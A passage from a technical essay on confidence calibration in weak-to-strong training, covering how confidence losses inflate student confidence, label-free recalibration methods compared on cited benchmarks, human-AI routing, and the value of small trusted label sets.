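When the student and supervisor disagree, a simple rule is to accept the more confident model's answer. With the idealised student, this rule selects the student's answer whenever the supervisor's confidence is below 1/(2 − α), regardless of how accurate the student is. That threshold is 0.67 at α = 0.5 and 0.80 at α = 0.75.

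The shortcut makes more sense if both models are calibrated first, since their probabilities then mean the same thing. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* by Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) split the questions in five language benchmarks between a small and a large Llama model. With the same share of questions going to each model, routing by calibrated confidence was more accurate than routing by raw confidence on all five benchmarks. On image classification, where the small model was already well calibrated, the two methods did about equally well. Calibration would therefore still matter here under a fixed budget, because the router compares one model's confidence with another's.

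### Can people and models cover for each other?

A human overseer may provide more independent evidence than another model would. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) proposes routing each item to a human or an AI rater based on the AI's confidence, and notes that this can beat either rater alone if their errors differ. Shi and colleagues test this on oversight tasks and find a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, and people were right on a further 12.7% where it was wrong, so perfect routing would have reached 78.0% accuracy.

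Real routers fell far short of that. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence signals, calibration methods and rater–model pairs. Even when they used the test results to choose the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better single source's. One reason is that, in their tests, lower calibration error didn't necessarily make a confidence signal better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This is a harder test than routing between a small and a large model, because people and Sonnet were about equally accurate overall, so a router had to identify which was right on each item.

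Showing people the model's suggestions didn't solve the problem either. When Sonnet was wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, compared with only 20.6% for committees that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. The comparison is observational, so the suggestions may not explain the whole drop. The researchers had hidden the model's confidence and shuffled the candidates to discourage deference, so an interface that displayed an inflated confidence of 97% beside one answer could well do worse.

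If another model replaces the human overseer, it may approve the student's confident errors when the two models make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. They also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

### When the labels train another model

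Developers may want to use a strong student as the supervisor of a still stronger model. If each model in the chain trains with a confidence loss and agrees with the one before, its remaining doubt shrinks to a share 1 − α of what it was. A first weak label of 0.6 then develops as follows, assuming freely adjustable predictions:

| Confidence weight α | First label | First student | Second student | Third student |
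|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.975 | 0.994 |

In this calculation, confidence can rise without the answers improving. If the first label was calibrated and no model adds information, 40% of these answers are wrong at every stage, but the third student's confidence at α = 0.75 implies an error rate below 1%.

A weaker confidence term is also enough to make later models overconfident. The first student's higher confidence may be justified, but if it reports 0.9 and the second student is right 90% of the time, the tipping point derived earlier is zero, and any further confidence term makes the second student overconfident on average. Dropping the confidence loss at that stage would stop the overconfidence from growing, but a student trained without it on overconfident labels would still learn to reproduce them.

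Inflated labels also weaken methods that treat some labels as more reliable than others. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains a stronger model on preference labels using the confidence scores of a weak one. If training weighted each label in proportion to its confidence, a label of 0.9 would count 1.5 times as much as one of 0.6. A confidence loss at α = 0.75 raises the two labels to 0.975 and 0.90, so the first would count only 1.08 times as much. A filter that keeps only labels above 0.8 would drop the second label before the confidence loss but keep it afterwards.

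Other models could check the labels before anyone trains on them. Hao and colleagues flag a label as suspect when two models both confidently disagree with it. On ImageNet, human annotators confirmed about two thirds of the label errors that this method flagged and an older method missed. The method works best when the checking models are independent of each other, and they also need to be independent of whatever produced the labels. A model trained on the student's labels is likely to repeat the student's mistakes, and a confidence loss would make it more confident in them. The worst labels could therefore pass the check.

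## Can calibration be restored without true labels?

Temperature scaling could remove much of an overconfident student's calibration error, but it requires true labels, and labels from a different task can make calibration worse. Jin and colleagues fitted a temperature for a Llama-3.1 chat model on general question-answering data and applied it to multiple-choice exams. ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.251. A temperature fitted on exam questions reduced it to 0.022.

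### Weak labels instead of true ones

Weak labels are plentiful, so developers might fit the temperature on those. The procedure is the same except that the log loss uses *w*, which calibrates the student to agreement with its supervisor. If the weak labels are hard, the fit brings average confidence close to the agreement rate, so the error is the gap between accuracy and agreement, which the earlier formula gives.

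Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time. If a student copies 30% of its mistakes, the student's accuracy is 12 points higher than its rate of agreement with the supervisor, so the temperature leaves it about 12 points underconfident. A student that copies 80% ends up about 18 points overconfident. Developers could tell which case they have from the student's accuracy, but they can't measure that without true labels.

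Another idea is to undo the confidence loss with algebra. Solving the resting-point formula for the weak label gives

$$w = \frac{f - \alpha h}{1-\alpha}$$

At α = 0.75, the formula turns a prediction of 0.90 with *h* = 1 into (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.60. It also turns a prediction of 0.15 with *h* = 0 into 0.60, which reverses the student's answer. Both results are the supervisor's probability, which is already available by running the supervisor. The formula can't recover the student's own confidence, because hardening rounded it to 0 or 1 before it entered the target.

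The arithmetic would also fail for real students. It would turn a prediction of 0.60 with *h* = 1 into −0.60, which isn't a probability, and multiply any departure from the resting point by four.

### Fitting the temperature where two models agree

Better label-free methods start from a pattern in language models. Pre-trained models are often well calibrated, and become overconfident when developers train them further to follow instructions and please users. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the pre-trained version to fit a temperature for the post-trained one:

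1. Run both models on unlabelled questions from the task.
2. Drop every question on which their top answers differ.
3. On the remaining questions, find the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the pre-trained model's, as measured by KL divergence. Apply it to all of the post-trained model's answers.

The second step matters because, where the models disagree, the pre-trained model's confidence is in a different answer. In a yes-or-no task, the pre-trained model then assigns the post-trained model's answer a probability below 0.5. No finite temperature can lower the post-trained model's confidence below 0.5, so every disagreement raises the fitted temperature. When Luo and colleagues fitted the temperature on all questions, the models became underconfident.

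The agreement-only version reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.68% to 8.60%, averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU. Temperature scaling with true labels reduced it to 9.75%. The temperatures fitted to true labels were probably imprecise, because MMLU's validation set has only about 27 questions per subject and a 0-or-1 outcome is a much noisier target than another model's probability. This would help explain the higher ECE. Some of the ECE remaining under both methods is also due to chance, since each subject has only about 250 test questions.

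The two models don't have to be versions of each other. Luo and colleagues used three much smaller pre-trained models to calibrate GPT-4o on medical exam questions, and its ECE fell from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%. This result is the closest to calibrating a strong student with a weak supervisor.

Expecting the same from weak-to-strong students would be risky, though. If a model's confidence matches that of a calibrated reference on every question, its average confidence equals the reference's accuracy, so its ECE is at least the gap between the two models' accuracies. (Luo and colleagues give a formula for this, but as printed it multiplies the gap by the disagreement rate, which counts disagreement twice.) On SciQ, the student trained with the confidence loss was 11 points more accurate than its supervisor, GPT2-Large, so matching the supervisor's confidence would give it an ECE of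 at least 0.11 even if the supervisor were perfectly calibrated.

Dropping the disagreements doesn't fully solve this, because agreement is evidence that the shared answer is right. The earlier student is right 90% of the time and makes its errors independently of the supervisor. When it agrees with a weak label of 0.6, the shared answer is right 93% of the time, but the method sets the student's confidence to 0.60. Pre-trained and post-trained versions of one model share most of their knowledge, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

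### Projecting onto a calibrated reference

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts with a strong, miscalibrated model and a weaker reference, but it assumes only that the reference is calibrated. In its example, the strong model forecasts a 10% chance on half of the cases and 70% on the other half, while the reference always forecasts 50%. If the reference is calibrated, the event happens half the time. The strong model's forecasts average 40%, so it can't be calibrated too.

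The method first counts how often each pair of forecasts occurs on unlabelled data. It then considers every possible set of outcomes under which the reference would be calibrated. Each set implies a true frequency for the "10%" cases and another for the "70%" cases. In this example, the only requirement is that the two frequencies average 50%. From the pairs of frequencies that meet it, the method picks the one closest to the original forecasts. With squared error as the distance, this is 20% and 80%.

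The corrected forecasts have a Brier score exactly 0.01 lower than the originals, whichever permitted pair is the true one. This holds even if the event happened in 90% of the "10%" cases and 10% of the "70%" cases. The guaranteed improvement can therefore be very small compared with the error that remains.

Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when the two models can't both be calibrated. If some set of outcomes would make both calibrated, the method doesn't change the strong model. The guarantee applies to whichever proper loss the developer chooses, so it doesn't cover expected calibration error (ECE), which isn't a proper loss.

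They also extend the guarantee to a reference with some calibration error, but this version is loose. In the example, it guarantees nothing once the reference is off by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. A direct calculation shows that the correction still helps unless the event's true rate is below 45%. The two weak supervisors measured earlier had ECEs of 0.04 to 0.05, so developers may have to rely on tests rather than the theorem.

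Those tests used three families of 8-billion-parameter language models, with the pre-trained version as the reference. Here are the ECEs on two sets of multiple-choice questions, including Kong and colleagues' own runs of the agreement-only method:

| Dataset | Model | Uncorrected | Agreement-only temperature | Projection | Temperature from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen3 | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
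| MMLU-Redux | Llama-3.1 | 0.253 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| MMLU-Redux | Ministral-3 | 0.166 | 0.091 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen3 | 0.136 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1 | 0.210 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| CommonsenseQA | Ministral-3 | 0.169 | 0.167 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

Projection reduced ECE by more than 40% every time and left accuracy almost unchanged. Neither label-free method was reliably better. Projection did worse on both Llama rows, which Kong and colleagues attribute to a reference that made unusually many low-confidence predictions. The agreement-only temperature barely improved Ministral's calibration on CommonsenseQA. When Kong and colleagues used a control reference that gave every option the same probability, Qwen3's ECE on MMLU-Redux fell only to 0.115, so most of the gain came from information in the real reference.

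### What would happen to a student trained with a confidence loss?

None of these tests involved a weak-to-strong student, but an artificial case shows what to expect. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on every question and is calibrated, so 60% of the correct answers are "yes". At α = 0.75, an idealised student reports 0.90 when it answers "yes" and 0.15 when it answers "no". Compare a student that copies the supervisor, one that answers "yes" to a random 60% of questions, and one that is always right:

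| Student | Accuracy | Mean confidence after training | Temperature from all weak labels | Agreement-only temperature | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the supervisor | 60% | 90% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Guesses | 52% | 88% | 53% | 59% | 88% |
| Always right | 100% | 88% | 53% | 59% | 88% |

All three methods restore the copier's calibration, but they can't distinguish the guesser from the perfect student, because the two produce identical unlabelled data. Any method that sees only model outputs has to give both the same confidence, although the guesser is right about half the time and the perfect student is always right.

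Projection changes neither of them, since 0.90 on 60% of questions and 0.15 on the rest average 0.60, which matches the supervisor's label. More generally, if the student answers "yes" to a share *w* of the items with weak label *w*, its predictions on them average (1 − α)*w* + α*w* = *w*, so projection doesn't change them at any α. If the supervisor is calibrated, a perfect student always answers "yes" in this proportion.

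Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for linear students and squared error. They construct two possible truths that fit the same inputs, weak supervisors and trained students. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 1 higher than that supervisor's under one truth and 3 lower under the other. Without true labels, no procedure for telling whether the student has improved on its supervisor can beat a coin toss in the worse of the two cases. Their result isn't about calibration, but a label-free correction lacks the same information about the student's accuracy relative to its supervisor.

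A weak supervisor would meet some of the assumptions behind these methods. Unlabelled questions are easy to collect, and yes-or-no outputs keep the projection small, though Kong and colleagues warn that the projection may be infeasible for open-ended answers. Weak labels have also been well calibrated where researchers checked them, but those checks used questions with known answers. On harder questions, the supervisor could be badly calibrated without anyone noticing. A human supervisor who gives only verdicts also provides no probabilities to match. Finally, the supervisor's knowledge may differ more from the student's than a pre-trained model's knowledge differs from that of its post-trained version.

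That last problem suggests a different reference, the student's own pre-trained version, prompted to do the task. It has most of the student's knowledge but wasn't trained on the weak labels or with the confidence term. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for ordinary chat models. It keeps the post-trained model's answer but takes the confidence from the probabilities that the pre-trained version gives to the same words. On average, its ECE was 42.9% lower than that of the best other label-free method, but the results varied a lot between datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.453 to 0.246 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. A temperature fitted on true labels reduced ECE on Natural Questions to 0.046.

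Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that confidence taken from pre-trained models was poorly calibrated for models that reason before answering. Their alternative samples two responses to each unlabelled question, records whether the answers match, and fits a rising step function that predicts a match from the first response's confidence. It needs no second model. Across 36 combinations of models and datasets, versions of this method had an average ECE of 0.069 to 0.084, compared with 0.197 for raw token probabilities.

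The guarantee for this method covers only agreement with the model's own answers. The method is therefore circular for a student that gives one probability and no reasoning. If the student gives "yes" an inflated probability of 0.9, a second sample matches "yes" 90% of the time, so the method returns 0.9 again.

### Changing the training

Developers could instead try to prevent the overconfidence, most simply by lowering α. At α = 0.2, a weak label of 0.6 becomes 0.68 when the student agrees, instead of 0.90 at α = 0.75. Yao and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy when they tested this weight in weak-to-strong training, but they didn't report the student's calibration. Lowering α is likely to reduce accuracy most where the confidence loss helps most. Burns and colleagues got their biggest gains with weights of up to 0.75, and much of that improvement could disappear at 0.2, where even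 a moderately confident weak label can overturn the student's answer.

Turning off the confidence term before training ends has been studied less. Burns and colleagues raised α early in training and didn't test switching it off later, though someone else may have. The derivation suggests that once α returns to 0, every freely adjustable prediction drifts back to its weak label, which undoes the student's corrections as well as its overconfidence. With a weak label of 0.6, a prediction of 0.90 falls towards 0.60, while one of 0.15 rises towards 0.60 and changes from "no" to "yes". By the time the second prediction reaches 0.5, the first has fallen only to about 0.70. A short final phase could therefore remove some overconfidence without changing any answers, but a long one would become plain weak-label training. Developers would also need to know when to stop, and if they judged this by agreement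 with held-out weak labels, they would tend to stop too late.

Penalizing confidence directly can reduce accuracy. Jin and colleagues trained chat models to raise the entropy of their predictions while still fitting the training answers. A confidence loss does the opposite, so their results give some idea of how reversing one would affect accuracy. On multiple-choice questions from outside the training data, Llama-3.1's ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.105 and its accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but its accuracy dropped from 59.8% to 51.6%. With a simpler entropy bonus, Mistral's accuracy fell to 44.2%. These weren't weak-to-strong experiments, and accuracy could fall further in weak-to-strong training because the push towards confidence protects the student's corrections.

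A separate confidence output avoids this conflict. The confidence loss trains the answer, and a second output states how likely that answer is to be right. Kong and colleagues use a proper loss for such a pair. If *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is (*c* − *z*)² − *z*. For an answer with a chance *q* of being right, its expected value is

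$$(c-q)^2 - q^2$$

The first term is lowest when the stated confidence matches the model's actual confidence, and the second rewards choosing the likeliest answer. But the loss requires a value for *z*. If the supervisor supplies it, the first term is lowest when the model states the probability that the supervisor agrees with its answer, which is the same problem as with fitting a temperature on weak labels.

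The closest weak-to-strong test of a second output is in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which trained a P(IK) output on true labels. Adding it didn't seem to reduce accuracy, but the researchers didn't report its calibration. Outside weak-to-strong training, *CALIBER* (2026) trains language models to report confidence both before and after reasoning. On two question sets unlike its training data, it had a lower ECE than the best method that reports confidence only once. If the second output reads from a frozen copy of the student, it can't affect the answers, so this change carries the least risk to accuracy.

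### How far would a small trusted set go?

Even a few true labels provide information that label-free methods lack. Luo and colleagues fitted temperatures on about 27 labelled questions per subject, which removed more than half of Gemma's ECE. With 400 labels per dataset, Zollo and colleagues' method reached an average ECE of 0.051, compared with 0.069 for its best version without labels.

Labels can also show whether a reference is worth using. Kong and colleagues counted how many labels they needed before the pre-trained model had a lower ECE than the post-trained one in at least 97.5% of random samples. The average was between 48 and 197 in eight of nine settings, and 750 in the ninth. The 750 figure is probably too low for new data, because they drew the samples from a pool of only 1,221 questions, and samples of that size overlap heavily.

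A trusted set could also help choose α. For a student that is right 75% of the time with a mean weak-label support of 0.6, the earlier formula gives a tipping point of 0.375. With 100 randomly chosen labels, the 95% interval for the student's accuracy runs from about 67% to 83%, so the tipping point could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.59. With 400 labels, the tipping point's range narrows to 0.27–0.48. Changing α also changes the student's accuracy, so this estimate would be a starting point for a second training run.

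Developers can estimate the student's accuracy more precisely with the same number of true labels by labelling only questions on which the student and supervisor disagree. If the supervisor is calibrated, its mean confidence gives its accuracy. The earlier formula then gives the student's accuracy from the share of disagreements in which the student is right, and only that share needs true labels. In the earlier example, where the two disagree on 15% of questions and the student is right on 61% of those, 100 labels on randomly chosen disagreements give the student's accuracy to within about 3 points, compared with about 7 points for 100 labels spread over all questions. Similarly, in Li and Cai's theory, the number of true labels needed to choose among weak supervisors depends on the few quantities that unlabelled data cannot determine, not on the size of the student's representation. The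 gain in precision depends on the supervisor being calibrated, though, because any error in its estimated accuracy produces the same error in the student's.

Knowing the student's average accuracy isn't enough to correct every probability. A confidence loss raises doubtful predictions more than clear ones, and a single temperature can't reverse that. For example, if a student only copies a calibrated supervisor at α = 0.75, the supervisor's 0.60 becomes 0.90 and its 0.99 becomes 0.9975. The temperature that returns 0.90 to 0.60 also lowers 0.9975 to 0.75, well below the correct 0.99. A more flexible correction needs enough labels at each level of confidence, and the rare, confident mistakes take the most labels to find.

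The trusted questions also have to resemble the ones that matter. People can usually verify answers to the easier questions in a task, and a temperature fitted on those will tend to leave the student overconfident on the harder ones.

Labels from easier sources may be more useful for cleaning the weak labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal state whether its answer was right. They trained it on labelled MMLU questions, applied it to five other sets of multiple-choice questions and kept only the answers it rated most likely to be right. OLMo2-7B reached 73.7% accuracy when trained on those answers, compared with 69.3% when trained on randomly chosen weak labels and 73.8% when trained on true ones. Filtering that works this well would leave little for a confidence loss to add.

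The reported results include the students' accuracy but not their calibration, and the students trained on answers without probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, 98% of the retained answers were right, so near-certainty would be almost justified. On hard competition maths, only 69% were right, so a student that learned to reproduce those answers with certainty would be badly overconfident. The network's predictions also became less reliable when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.
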